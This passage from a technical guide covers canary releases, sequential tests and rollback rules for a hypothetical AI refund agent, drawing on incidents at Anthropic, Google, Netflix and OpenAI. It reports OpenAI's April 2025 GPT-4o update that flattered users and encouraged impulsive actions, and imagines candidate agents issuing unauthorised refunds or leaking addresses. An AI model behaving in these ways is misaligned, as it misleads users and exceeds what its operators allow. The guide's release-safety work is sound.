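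Simulated customers can continue the conversation because they respond to what the candidate said. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank used them with simulated tools. Failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with those in live use, but the comparison covered only four released versions of one agent. The team then tried 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, the model it chose raised the share of customers who needed no human help by 8.82 percentage points. Nubank uses simulation to find large differences and leaves smaller ones to live tests. Simulated tools also cannot reveal a fault in the real payment service.

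A human approval stage can come between a shadow test and full access. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outward actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole sequence. Lonkar recommends a shadow or approval stage for agents that change records, because rolling back to the old version cannot reverse what the new one has already done.

If a quarter of the refund agent's conversations lead to a refund, staff would have to review about 50 refunds during the 1% stage. At 25% of traffic, they would have to review 1,250 a day, so reviewing each refund before it is paid is practical only in the early stages. The team should count every unauthorised refund that staff reject as a safety event, even though no money moved.

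### How a small exposure grew at Anthropic

A canary stage's planned percentage limits harm only if actual exposure stays close to it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The company was already releasing changes to small canary groups first, but the postmortem does not include those groups' results for these faults.

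The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to the company's load balancing caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, about 20 times the initial share, although nobody had decided to expand a release.

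Routing was also "sticky", so after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the overall percentage suggests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults came from changes in late August. One change occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the company's chips, and could make the model skip the most likely next token. This bug appeared only with certain configurations and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

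Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

A team that watches only the overall figures can miss a large fault that affects a small share of traffic. Suppose a similar routing error cut the refund agent's success rate by ten points in the conversations it affected. At 0.8% of traffic, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 points, too little to notice. Comparing the two groups of servers would reveal the full ten-point drop, and 160 affected conversations a day would be enough to detect it within about a day. The refund team should record which version and which servers handled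 each conversation, and check the candidate's actual share of traffic every day. After these incidents, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the one in load balancing.

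## Deciding when to advance, hold or roll back a canary

At each check, the refund team can advance the candidate to a larger share of conversations, hold the share while more results arrive, or roll back to the baseline. All three decisions depend on comparing the candidate with the baseline, and a statistical test can't correct for an unfair comparison.

### Why the control must run at the same time

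Google advises against switching all traffic to the candidate and comparing its results with the baseline's from the day or week before, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in the measures that a service tracks. Suppose the baseline refund agent succeeds in 84% of Sunday's conversations, which tend to be simple, and 78% of Monday's. If the team switches to an equally good candidate on Monday morning, the success rate will be six points lower than Sunday's. With 20,000 conversations on each day, that drop is about 15 standard errors, so a significance test would lead the team to reject the candidate.

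Suppliers can cause the same confusion. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic about a faulty upgrade to the software that runs its models. For 56.5 hours in late August 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 produced worse answers or problems with tool calls. If the refund agent had used that model, a candidate released on the second day would have looked worse than the baseline had a week earlier. A control running at the same time would have got worse too, so the team would have had no reason to blame the candidate.

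The two groups also need similar users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. If the canary group were experienced volunteers and the control group were newcomers, the candidate would have nearly twice the interruption rate even if the two versions were identical.

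A fair comparison can still miss a fault that affects both groups. If the refund candidate slows the order database by sending it too many queries, the baseline's customers will suffer too and the gap between the versions will stay small. Google therefore recommends absolute limits alongside the comparison. The refund team might stop the rollout whenever success in either group falls below 70%, then find out which version is responsible.

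The period a measure covers must also fit inside the canary. In an example from Google, a canary lasts 30 minutes but the team judges it by errors per hour, so the count includes errors from before the canary began. A dashboard of complaints from the past seven days would cause the same problem in a two-day stage.

### How Google's canary service reaches a verdict

Davidovič and Beyer describe how Google's Canary Analysis Service automates the comparison. A separate release tool sets up the canary, then specifies which machines or processes belong to the canary and the control and which period to compare. The service runs a set of checks. Each check applies a statistical function to one measure from both groups, such as the crash rate, and returns pass or fail. If any check fails, the service returns an overall fail. The release tool then advances the release, rolls it back or alerts a person.

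The service gives no p-value or confidence score, because every release tool would then need its own rule for interpreting it. This keeps the decision in one place, but a rule that rejects a release if any check fails can block many good releases. To reduce this problem, the service records the results of similar past releases and ignores a failed check if it usually failed in those releases too. But if somebody keeps retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the service will eventually treat the fault as normal.

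The service is lenient when data are scarce. In practice it needs at least five minutes of data. If the release tool doesn't set an end time, the service can choose how long to wait. It returns a third verdict, "none", only when the underlying infrastructure is unavailable. If a measure has no history, the service tries to build one from past releases and, if it can't, uses its most generous settings.

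These choices suit a company with enormous traffic, and Davidovič and Beyer believe the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. The same choices suit the refund agent less well, because its 5% canary handles only a few conversations in five minutes. The refund team should hold by default until the canary reaches the minimum exposure for its stage, and should also hold if monitoring breaks.

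### Why an ordinary test fails under repeated checking

People watching a canary want to check the results often, because each hour of delay may harm more customers. As with a test suite, repeated checks push an ordinary significance test's false-alarm rate above 5%, and the rate can rise much further if people check the canary all day.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) measured how repeated checking affects false alarms at the streaming company Netflix, where developers had been checking canaries repeatedly. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations per version. Two common tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons, while a sequential test raised none.

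*Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* explains that whether Bayesian methods avoid the problem depends on the stopping rule. A team that treats all effects as equally likely at first, then stops as soon as one version has a 95% probability of being better, gets the same false-alarm rate as a team that keeps checking an ordinary test. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another did, and stopping when it crosses a threshold does control false alarms.

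### A sequential test for failure counts

Lindon and Malek use a Bayes factor to compare failure counts. Their test takes up the earlier observation that if the versions are equally good, the canary's share of failures should match its share of traffic. It updates a score after every failure. Let s be the canary's share of traffic, c the number of canary failures so far and b the number of control failures so far. The score starts at 1, and the team then follows these steps:

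- If the next failure occurs in the canary, multiply the score by (c + 1) / (c + b + 2), then divide it by s.
- If the next failure occurs in the control, multiply the score by (b + 1) / (c + b + 2), then divide it by 1 − s.
- Stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% false-alarm limit.

The fraction in each step is a prediction based on the failures so far, starting from the assumption that every split of failures between canary and control is equally likely. If the two versions were equally good, the prediction would be the traffic share, so dividing by that share compares the two predictions. The score therefore rises when failures occur in the canary more often than its share of traffic would explain.

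Suppose the refund canary has 5% of traffic and seven wrong emails arrive in this order:

| Failure | Group | Score multiplied by | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Canary | 6.67 | 3.5 |
| 3 | Control | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Control | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Canary | 6.67 | 7.8 |
| 6 | Control | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| 7 | Canary | 7.50 | 35.1 |

The score passes 20 at the seventh failure, and the team rolls back. A high score can also mean that the canary has surprisingly few failures, so the team should check whether the failure count is unusually high or unusually low before acting.

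The guarantee holds at any time because the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the versions are equally good, the next failure occurs in the canary with probability s. Weighting each possible change in the score by its probability cancels the division by s or 1 − s and leaves (c + 1) / (c + b + 2) + (b + 1) / (c + b + 2), which equals 1, so the score stays the same on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1, can't go into debt and stops on reaching 20 will reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average final amount would exceed the starting money. This result, known as Ville's inequality, applies however often the team looks and however long the canary runs.

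The guarantee covers one score. If the team starts a new score in each of three stages, the total chance of a false alarm can reach 14%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 60 brings it back below 5%.

The sequential test detects problems more slowly than a single test. With equal traffic and no control failures, the score reaches 16 after seven canary failures and 28.4 after eight, so it takes eight failures to pass 20, whereas a single one-sided test needs five. With a 5% canary and ten control failures, the sequential test needs five canary failures instead of three. If the candidate sends wrong emails at ten times the baseline's rate, the score will be above 20 at the end of the first day about 66% of the time, while a single test at that point would detect the rise 87% of the time. The sequential test's chance of detecting the rise reaches about 92% by the end of the second day.

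### What sequential tests caught at Netflix

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe two faulty releases of Netflix's viewing software. The first made programmes slower to start after a viewer pressed play. Their test compares the whole distribution of delays rather than the average, because a few very long waits can drive away viewers whose connections are already slow. It detected the slowdown after about 65 seconds, with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds.

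The second release had a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device. The test detected after 11 seconds that successful starts were arriving less often. The company's previous method, which used ordinary tests at a fixed time, would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect either fault. Lindon and Malek report a faster case at an unnamed streaming company, where their count-based test took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

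These times depend on Netflix's traffic. On the refund canary, the same method will take hours or days to detect most faults. It helps a small team because somebody can check the results every morning without raising the false-alarm rate.

A test that can only raise an alarm also gives the team no signal to advance, and it may keep running if there is no difference. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule. The team sets a tolerance in advance and accepts the candidate once the interval for the difference lies entirely within it. By their formula, a tolerance of five percentage points at every point of the distribution guarantees a decision by about 52,000 observations per version. With traffic split evenly, the refund agent would collect that many in just over five days. For the success rate alone, the team can use the less demanding non-inferiority test, with limits that allow for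 repeated checks.

The choice of sequential method greatly affects power. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares several methods in a simulation with 500 observations per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An ordinary one-sided test, run once at the end, would detect this effect about 93% of the time.

| Method | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| Group sequential test, correct planned size | 89–93% |
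| Group sequential test, planned size 50% too large | 71–83% |
| Mixture sequential test, valid at any time | 67–77% |
| 14 ordinary tests, each at one fourteenth of 5% | 75% |

A group sequential test divides the 5% false-alarm allowance among a series of checks up to a planned maximum sample. It loses little power, but continuing past that maximum raises the false-alarm rate to 7–8%. The mixture test, from the same family as Lindon and Malek's score, needs no planned sample size.

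Spotify uses group sequential tests because its data arrive in daily batches and it can usually predict the size of an experiment. The refund team can do the same for its success rate, checking once a day. For failures that might require an immediate rollback, it should use the score, which it can update as each failure arrives. This approach also suits customer complaints. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) presents a related method for events such as support calls, which gives an interval for the difference between versions that stays valid at every moment.

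### What to measure for an agent

A streaming company can judge a canary by how many streams start successfully. But an agent can complete every step without an error and still do the wrong thing, so the refund team needs several measures, each with its own delay and errors.

| Measure | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Seconds | The agent may recover from an error, and a wrong refund may cause none |
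| Takeovers by staff | Minutes | Staff may step in out of caution, or too late |
| Model-graded success | Minutes | The grader may miss failures or prefer one version's wording |
| Sampled human review | Hours to a day | Few conversations, and reviewers may disagree |
| Reversed refunds and other actions | Days | Staff reverse only the mistakes they find |
| Complaints | Days or weeks | Some customers never complain |

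Human takeovers are easy to misread. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions to Claude Code supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. A fall in takeovers can mean that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped paying attention. It probably meant improvement among Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success on their hardest tasks doubled. The refund team should record a reason for each takeover and count only those that correct a mistake as failures.

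A language model can grade every conversation, but its grades need regular checks against human ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the interruptions, but privacy constraints prevented it from inspecting the underlying data manually. The refund team can have staff review a random sample of conversations from both versions without telling them which version each came from. Reviewing 100 from each version would reliably detect only drops of about 18 percentage points or more in the success rate, so the sample is more useful for finding kinds of failure that existing measures miss.

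User complaints arrive late and seldom identify their cause. When users began reporting problems with Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic at first could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Three changes had caused the problems, but they affected different groups on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug in idle sessions hard to reproduce, and the company took over a week to find and confirm its cause. The refund team's record of which version handled each conversation would make such a search easier.

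Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measures and using the clearest ones, such as crashes and failed requests, in the first stage. For the refund agent, the team checks tool errors and takeovers first, then graded success and reversals in the larger stages. Before advancing, the team has to allow time for that stage's slower results to arrive.

### Long sessions and shared memory

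Some results change after the team has counted them. A refund conversation that looks successful on Monday may become a complaint on Wednesday. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) warns that standard sequential tests can raise far too many false alarms when a user's measurements keep changing in this way. The refund team can avoid this by counting each case once, at the end of a fixed window, such as three days after the customer's first message.

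Sessions can also outlast the stage. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, but the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes, and a session may contain many turns. If the team rolls back while the refund candidate is halfway through a case, it has to decide whether the candidate, the baseline or a person will finish that case. If the rollback follows a safety event, the team should remove the candidate's refund tool at once and have staff finish its open cases. If the reason is a slightly lower success rate, letting the candidate finish may cause less confusion.

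Stored memory can carry a fault from one version to the other. Suppose the candidate wrongly notes in a customer's file that the shop has approved a refund. A week after the rollback, the baseline may read the note and pay the refund. If both versions share these notes during the canary, the candidate's mistakes can also lower the baseline's success rate, which makes the candidate look better by comparison.

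The team can keep the candidate's notes in a separate store or label each note with the version that wrote it. After a rollback, the team can then remove or check the candidate's notes before the baseline reads them. A returning customer stays with the same version during the canary, so separate stores need not stop the agent from using its earlier notes about that customer.

### Actions that a rollback does not undo

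Rolling back sends later conversations to the old version, but it doesn't recover money the candidate has paid out, retract its emails or restore records it deleted. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent may make many calls in one conversation, so the share of conversations with an irreversible action can be much higher. The refund agent emails a confirmation after every refund, so at least a quarter of its conversations would include an irreversible action.

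A rollback plan therefore also has to cover completed actions. If a quarter of conversations lead to a refund, two days at 5% of traffic produce about 500 refunds. After finding a fault, the team would have to search these for the same mistake, pay customers who received too little and decide whether to ask those who received too much to return money. This is feasible only if the payment log records which version issued each refund. The team should practise the search before the canary starts, in case the log lacks the version number.

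Technical rollback can also be slow. The team should time it in advance and include that delay when it estimates how many customers a fault could affect. An emergency switch that removes the refund tool may work in seconds even if restoring the full baseline takes hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these methods can detect a fault only if someone has chosen a measure that responds to it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that passed its tests because no one had chosen such a measure. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

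The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety checks, hands-on tests by experts and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the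 update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the company acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had also trained the model on the same kind of ratings. Testing with more users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new model, and made the case for launching it look stronger.

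The refund team could make the same mistake by judging its candidate on customer satisfaction. An agent that approves doubtful refunds will please customers and receive fewer complaints. The improvement in satisfaction could be highly significant after 10,000 conversations, and a sequential test would confirm it sooner. Somebody has to compare the refunds with the policy to find the fault.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to consider an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch, and to act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals of them even when A/B results look good.

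That commitment gives testers' impressions real weight, but experts may feel uneasy about a good model simply because it is unfamiliar. OpenAI doesn't report how often such warnings prove wrong. The refund team can limit false blocks by having a reviewer's concern automatically trigger a hold rather than a rollback. The reviewer writes down what seems wrong and points to the conversations that prompted the concern. Someone else then looks for the same behaviour in a fresh sample from both versions, and the candidate's share of traffic stays the same until they have an answer.

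## Choosing which rule decides a given release

Holding a release is useful only if the team knows what evidence would end the hold. A hundred more conversations might settle a reviewer's doubt about the refund agent's tone, but they are too few to rule out a leak that happens once in 1,000 conversations. The team can work out what kind of evidence it needs by asking five questions about the fault it fears. The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later one irrelevant. For example, a fast rollback doesn't help a customer whose address the agent has already sent to a stranger.

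### Five questions, in order

1. *Can one occurrence do harm that nobody can undo?* If so, the team needs a fixed pass rule with a limit of zero before any customer meets the candidate, and a barrier outside the agent, such as a payment service that rejects large refunds. If staff can correct the harm, the team can wait for a second or third case.

2. *How often would the failure occur?* One pass through 40 tasks will almost certainly reveal a fault that spoils one run in ten. A one-in-100 fault takes about 300 runs to find reliably, and a one-in-1,000 fault takes ten times as many, which usually means looking for it in live traffic with a failure-count minimum. For a general drop in the success rate, the size of the drop matters instead. A few dozen tasks can reveal a fall of 30 points, but a fall of three points needs a canary.

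3. *How much live traffic is there?* At 20,000 conversations a day, a 5% canary collects 1,000 results by the next morning. At 50 a day it collects two or three, so people have to read the conversations instead.

4. *How fast and how complete is a rollback?* A slow rollback calls for a smaller canary, because more customers meet the fault before the baseline is back. To make the rollback complete, Song has the team record the prompts, model, tool definitions and policies that it released together, and restore them together. Restoring only the old prompt would create a third version that nobody had tested. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data. If the agent can destroy the backup, the answer to the first question is yes.

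5. *What does delay cost?* If the candidate really solves three points more, each week of extra testing forgoes 4,200 solved conversations. Xu and colleagues add the staff time spent keeping an experiment alive and the harm to users who stay on a worse version. Sometimes the team can't keep the baseline at all, because the provider is about to retire its model. Delay can then mean handing every conversation to staff.

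The table compares the four kinds of rule, using the refund agent's figures.

| Rule | What it can decide | False blocks | False passes | Who bears the harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test on 40 tasks | Whether the versions differ by about 19 points or more | At most 5% when it looks for a drop | Misses a 5-point drop about 95% of the time | Nobody during the test, every customer after a false pass | Hundreds more tasks to detect small changes |
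| Fixed pass rule, no events in 300 runs | Whether a defined event is common | None, if the agent never causes the event and staff check alarms | 5% at a rate of 1 in 100, 74% at 1 in 1,000 | Nobody during the test, every customer after a false pass | Writing varied tasks and running them |
| Minimum count, three wrong emails in 1,000 conversations | Whether a correctable failure has become much more common | 1.4% | 12% of tenfold rises, 81% of threefold rises | The first few customers affected | Reliable monitoring |
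| Canary, 5% for two days with a control | Whether the success rate has dropped by about 2.6 points or more | 2.5% | Smaller drops, and faults that take longer than two days to appear | Customers in the canary | Days of delay and two versions to run |

The first two rules use the company's tokens and staff time. The other two also put customers at risk without their agreement, which is a reason to find faults by testing before release where possible, even if live traffic would reveal them sooner.

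### A combined rule for the refund agent

Each rule misses faults that another can catch, so the refund team might combine them:

- The candidate completes 300 safety runs, each in a different situation, with no confirmed safety event.
- On the 40-task suite, the team blocks the candidate if its losses exceed its gains by six or more.
- The candidate gets 1% of traffic for one day. The team rolls back after one confirmed safety event, or if fewer than 70% of its 200 conversations succeed.
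- It then gets 5% for two days. The team rolls back after one confirmed safety event, or if the success rate at the end is significantly below the control's in a single two-sided test at the 5% level.

Six tasks is also the smallest gap that can be significant in a paired test, but this rule depends only on the net loss. A candidate that loses eight tasks and gains two fails, even though that split is not significant (p = 0.11).

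The next table compares three candidates. The first is identical to the baseline, which succeeds 80% of the time, and the second succeeds 75% of the time. The third succeeds as often as the baseline but sends a customer another person's address once in 1,000 runs or conversations. Each figure is the chance that a check stops a candidate that has reached it. The last column counts only stops caused by a leak.

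| Check | Unchanged agent | 5-point drop | New 1-in-1,000 leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 safety runs | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| 40-task suite | 1.2% | 7.5% | not counted |
| 1% of traffic for one day | under 0.1% | about 5% | 18% |
| 5% of traffic for two days | 2.5% | 99.9% | 86% |

The combined rule stops an unchanged agent just under 4% of the time, or about twice a year if the team releases weekly. The suite contributes only about 1%.

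The second candidate passes the suite more than nine times out of ten, but the 5% stage almost always stops it. By then it has failed about 110 more customers than the baseline would have, compared with 1,000 a day after a full release. The 5% stage would miss a two-point drop about 42% of the time.

The leaking candidate passes both the safety runs and the live stages about 8% of the time, because 0.999^2,500 is 0.08. The safety runs catch 26% of such candidates and the live stages catch 66%. Each catch in the live stages means a real customer's address has leaked. If the team adds a day at 25% of traffic, it will almost certainly find the fault in the remaining 8%, but about five customers' addresses will have leaked by the end of that day.

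Schultzberg and colleagues advise teams to write out the whole decision rule and calculate its error rates, rather than those of each separate test. If the refund team added ten independent measures, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, and any one alarm could stop the release, the rule would stop an unchanged agent about a quarter of the time.

### What would change these figures

The calculation assumes that 15% of tasks are discordant, that results are independent, and that the team detects every leak. It also assumes that a leak is as likely in a test run as in a live conversation.

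If 30% of tasks are discordant, the suite blocks an unchanged agent about 6% of the time and catches the five-point drop about 16% of the time. Raising the limit to eight or nine tasks can keep false blocks near 1%, but the suite then catches fewer real drops.

Dependence between runs weakens the safety test most. If the 300 runs repeat only 40 situations, and each situation either always or never causes a leak, the test catches 4% of leaking candidates instead of 26%. The chance that the leak escapes every check rises only from 8% to 11%, because most of the evidence comes from live conversations, but this means the fault is found in conversations with customers rather than in the test.

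Poor detection does more damage. If monitoring finds only half of the live leaks, the leaking candidate escapes 25% of the time. A fault that appears only when a customer returns after a week would escape every time, because the two stages last three days.

The result also depends on which conversations can trigger the fault. Suppose the candidate makes an unauthorised refund for one in 1,000 of the customers who press for one. At the earlier rate of one such customer in every 50 conversations, the two live stages include only about 44 of them. Adding 300 safety runs aimed at this behaviour gives 344 opportunities to observe the fault, which still goes undetected 71% of the time.

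Schultzberg and colleagues include tests of the experiment itself in the decision. One checks for a sample ratio mismatch, in which the groups' sizes differ from the planned split by more than chance explains. If 20,000 customers write in during the 5% stage, about 1,000 should reach the candidate. If only 850 do, the shortfall is nearly five standard deviations, so something is wrong with the assignment. The team should repair it and restart the stage, because the missing customers may be the ones for whom the candidate crashed.

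### The case for choosing the higher score

Some economists would object to using significance in this rule. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference isn't significant. Patients must receive one treatment or the other, and keeping the old one is also a choice. The service can't avoid that choice by deferring it, as *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains. Uncertainty matters when the service decides whether to pay for more research, but it doesn't by itself favour the old treatment.

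*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* tested a version of this argument on a completed trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health. With smaller samples, the trial was more likely to miss statistical significance on its main outcome, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed. Because this is one trial with a favourable result, it shows only that a significance test and an economic analysis can support different decisions.

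Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, calculated how many patients each criterion requires. They measure a rule by its regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by how much worse it is. If one version is ten points worse and a rule picks it 20% of the time, the rule's regret is two points. They found the smallest trial that keeps regret below a chosen limit for every possible pair of success rates.

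| Largest regret allowed | Patients per treatment if the higher score wins | Patients per treatment with a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 |

Six patients per treatment are enough because the rule only has to avoid choosing a much worse treatment too often, and large differences are easy to see. If the two treatments are within five points of each other, even the wrong choice keeps regret within the limit.

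The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. Suppose the candidate is truly five points better and 15% of tasks are discordant. A team that picks the version with the higher score on 40 tasks, and tosses a coin if they tie, picks the wrong one about 21% of the time. Its regret is about one point, or 210 conversations a day. A team that releases only after a significant improvement keeps the worse baseline about 95% of the time, and its regret is about 950 conversations a day. If switching has no drawbacks, 35 successes against 32 is therefore enough reason to prefer the candidate on success rate.

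Agent benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* simulated a buyer who tests 34 software-repair agents with a quarter of the money needed to test them fully, repeatedly dropping the weaker half. The buyer found the best affordable agent 60.5% of the time, and the chosen agent scored on average 1.4 points below the best. But the simulation measures success on the same 48 tasks, so the gap could be larger on new work.

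### Why safety needs a different criterion

The higher-score rule weighs both kinds of mistake equally, so releasing a version that is five points worse counts as much as rejecting one that is five points better. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) worked out rules for cases where one mistake matters more. Under this approach, a one-sided 5% test is the right choice if regret from wrongly adopting the new option counts about 102 times as much as regret from wrongly rejecting it. Few teams would give a small loss in success rate that much weight, but a leaked address could deserve more.

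If releasing a leaking agent costs the retailer 100 times as much as holding back a sound one, release is justified only when the probability that the candidate leaks is below about 1%. The candidate's three extra successes don't help estimate that probability.

Manski and Tetenov also add up everybody's outcomes. If a team applied that method to every consequence of a release, enough solved conversations could make up for a leaked address. The retailer's limit of zero leaks rules out that trade-off. A team that accepts the trade-off could instead set the number of solved conversations that make up for one leak, but it would have to defend that number to the people whose addresses leaked.

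Their sample sizes are also valid only if the trial represents everyone the decision affects. When the trial leaves out a group, the guaranteed limit on regret can't fall below that group's share of the population, even with a larger sample. If the refund suite omits a kind of conversation that makes up 5% of live traffic, the limit can't be lower than five percentage points. This is a reason to follow the suite with a canary even when the suite has a clear winner.

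A lenient criterion may also change what developers submit. If the version with the higher score is released, an edit that does nothing has an even chance of passing, so developers have less reason to discard weak ideas. Decision theory also takes training to use, and Schultzberg and colleagues keep to hypothesis tests partly because a company with many teams can't give each one an expert.

The combined rule is lenient on success rate because a bad candidate that passes the suite goes only to a small canary. Requiring the candidate to at least match the baseline on 40 tasks would block an unchanged agent 42% of the time. After the last stage, if the two versions cost the same to run, the refund team can reasonably release the one with the higher live success rate, but only if the candidate has also passed the safety rule.

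### What to do when the result is inconclusive

An unresolved safety check blocks the release. For the success rate, the team can either decide now or collect more evidence, and it can estimate which is better.

Suppose the candidate leads by half a point at the end of the 5% stage, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the team started with no opinion about the size of the difference, there is a 29% chance that the candidate is worse. Averaged over the possible differences, releasing it now would lose about 34 conversations a day compared with always releasing the better version. If another release will replace it in a week, knowing for certain which version is better would save at most about 240 conversations.

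Holding the candidate at 5% forgoes an expected 95 conversations a day, so after two and a half days the expected loss exceeds the most that further testing could gain. If the version will stay in use for a year, perfect knowledge is worth about 12,000 conversations, which easily justifies another week of testing.

If the candidate costs more to run, the refund team can calculate how much it must improve to cover the extra cost. For example, if it costs 200 more a day and each extra solved conversation saves 2, it must solve 100 more conversations a day, an improvement of half a percentage point.

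Every hold also needs an end date and a default decision. Without an end date, a hold keeps the baseline in use indefinitely, even though nobody has decided to keep it. In the automated system Xu and colleagues describe, a rollout fails if it passes its due date.

### Who may override a rule

More people should be able to stop a release than to continue one. Anyone on duty should be able to roll back the refund candidate, because a mistaken rollback delays the release by a few days. If the candidate fails a rule, advancing it anyway should require approval from someone who did not build it. If it fails a safety rule, only the person named in advance to grant waivers should decide.

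At LinkedIn, site reliability engineers and other stakeholders approve an automated rollout plan before it starts, and the plan then becomes read-only, so they argue about risk before they see the results (Xu et al.). In Song's approach, the business process owner decides what the agent must do, and engineers decide how to build and test it. The owner can change a requirement, but not simply because a candidate failed it.

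The block must also be enforced. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject an action without preventing it, from a gate, which controls what happens next. The refund team can test its gate by submitting a harmless candidate that deliberately breaks a rule and checking that the release tool refuses it. The team should also track how each overridden candidate performs. If these candidates usually do well, the rule may be too strict, and the team can change it before the next release.

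### Agents with little traffic

The combined rule doesn't work for an agent with 50 conversations a day, because the canary stages would take years. The agent's mistakes also affect fewer people, since a five-point drop means two or three more failed conversations a day.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in rare diseases. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* points out that conventional sample sizes don't depend on how many people the result will affect. In an example from *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, when fewer than 3,000 patients could benefit, the best trial size is zero and the regulator approves the treatment on prior belief alone. For larger populations, the best size grows roughly with the square root of the population. By that relationship, an agent with 1/400 of the refund agent's traffic would justify about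 1/20 as much testing.

That reasoning suits the success rate better than safety. In the example, the prior belief put the chance that the new treatment was beneficial at about 97%, and a team may not have that much confidence in a new agent. A leaked address also harms a small shop's customer as much as a large shop's. The small team should therefore keep the 300 safety runs, which don't depend on traffic. It can then release to everybody while staff approve every refund, which would be about 12 a day if a quarter of conversations lead to one. A one-in-1,000 fault would take 20 days to appear on average, and 60 days would give the team a 95% chance of seeing it.

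### Model weights that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't roll back the release, because people who have downloaded the weights keep their copies. It also can't limit the release to 1% of users, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

The developer can first run the model on its own servers, where canaries and rollbacks work, and publish the weights later. This reveals ordinary faults, but not what people will do once they can alter the model. They may retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse, and they can remove the developer's monitoring and access limits. A clean record on the hosted service is therefore weak evidence that altered copies are safe. Before publication, skilled testers should try to retrain the model for the harmful uses that concern the developer, and the fixed pass rule should apply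 to those altered copies too.

Delay hurts researchers and small companies, who can't inspect or adapt the model while they wait. But the developer can't undo publication, which favours holding the weights for now when the evidence about severe misuse is inconclusive, since it can still publish them later.

### When a canary must not discover the fault

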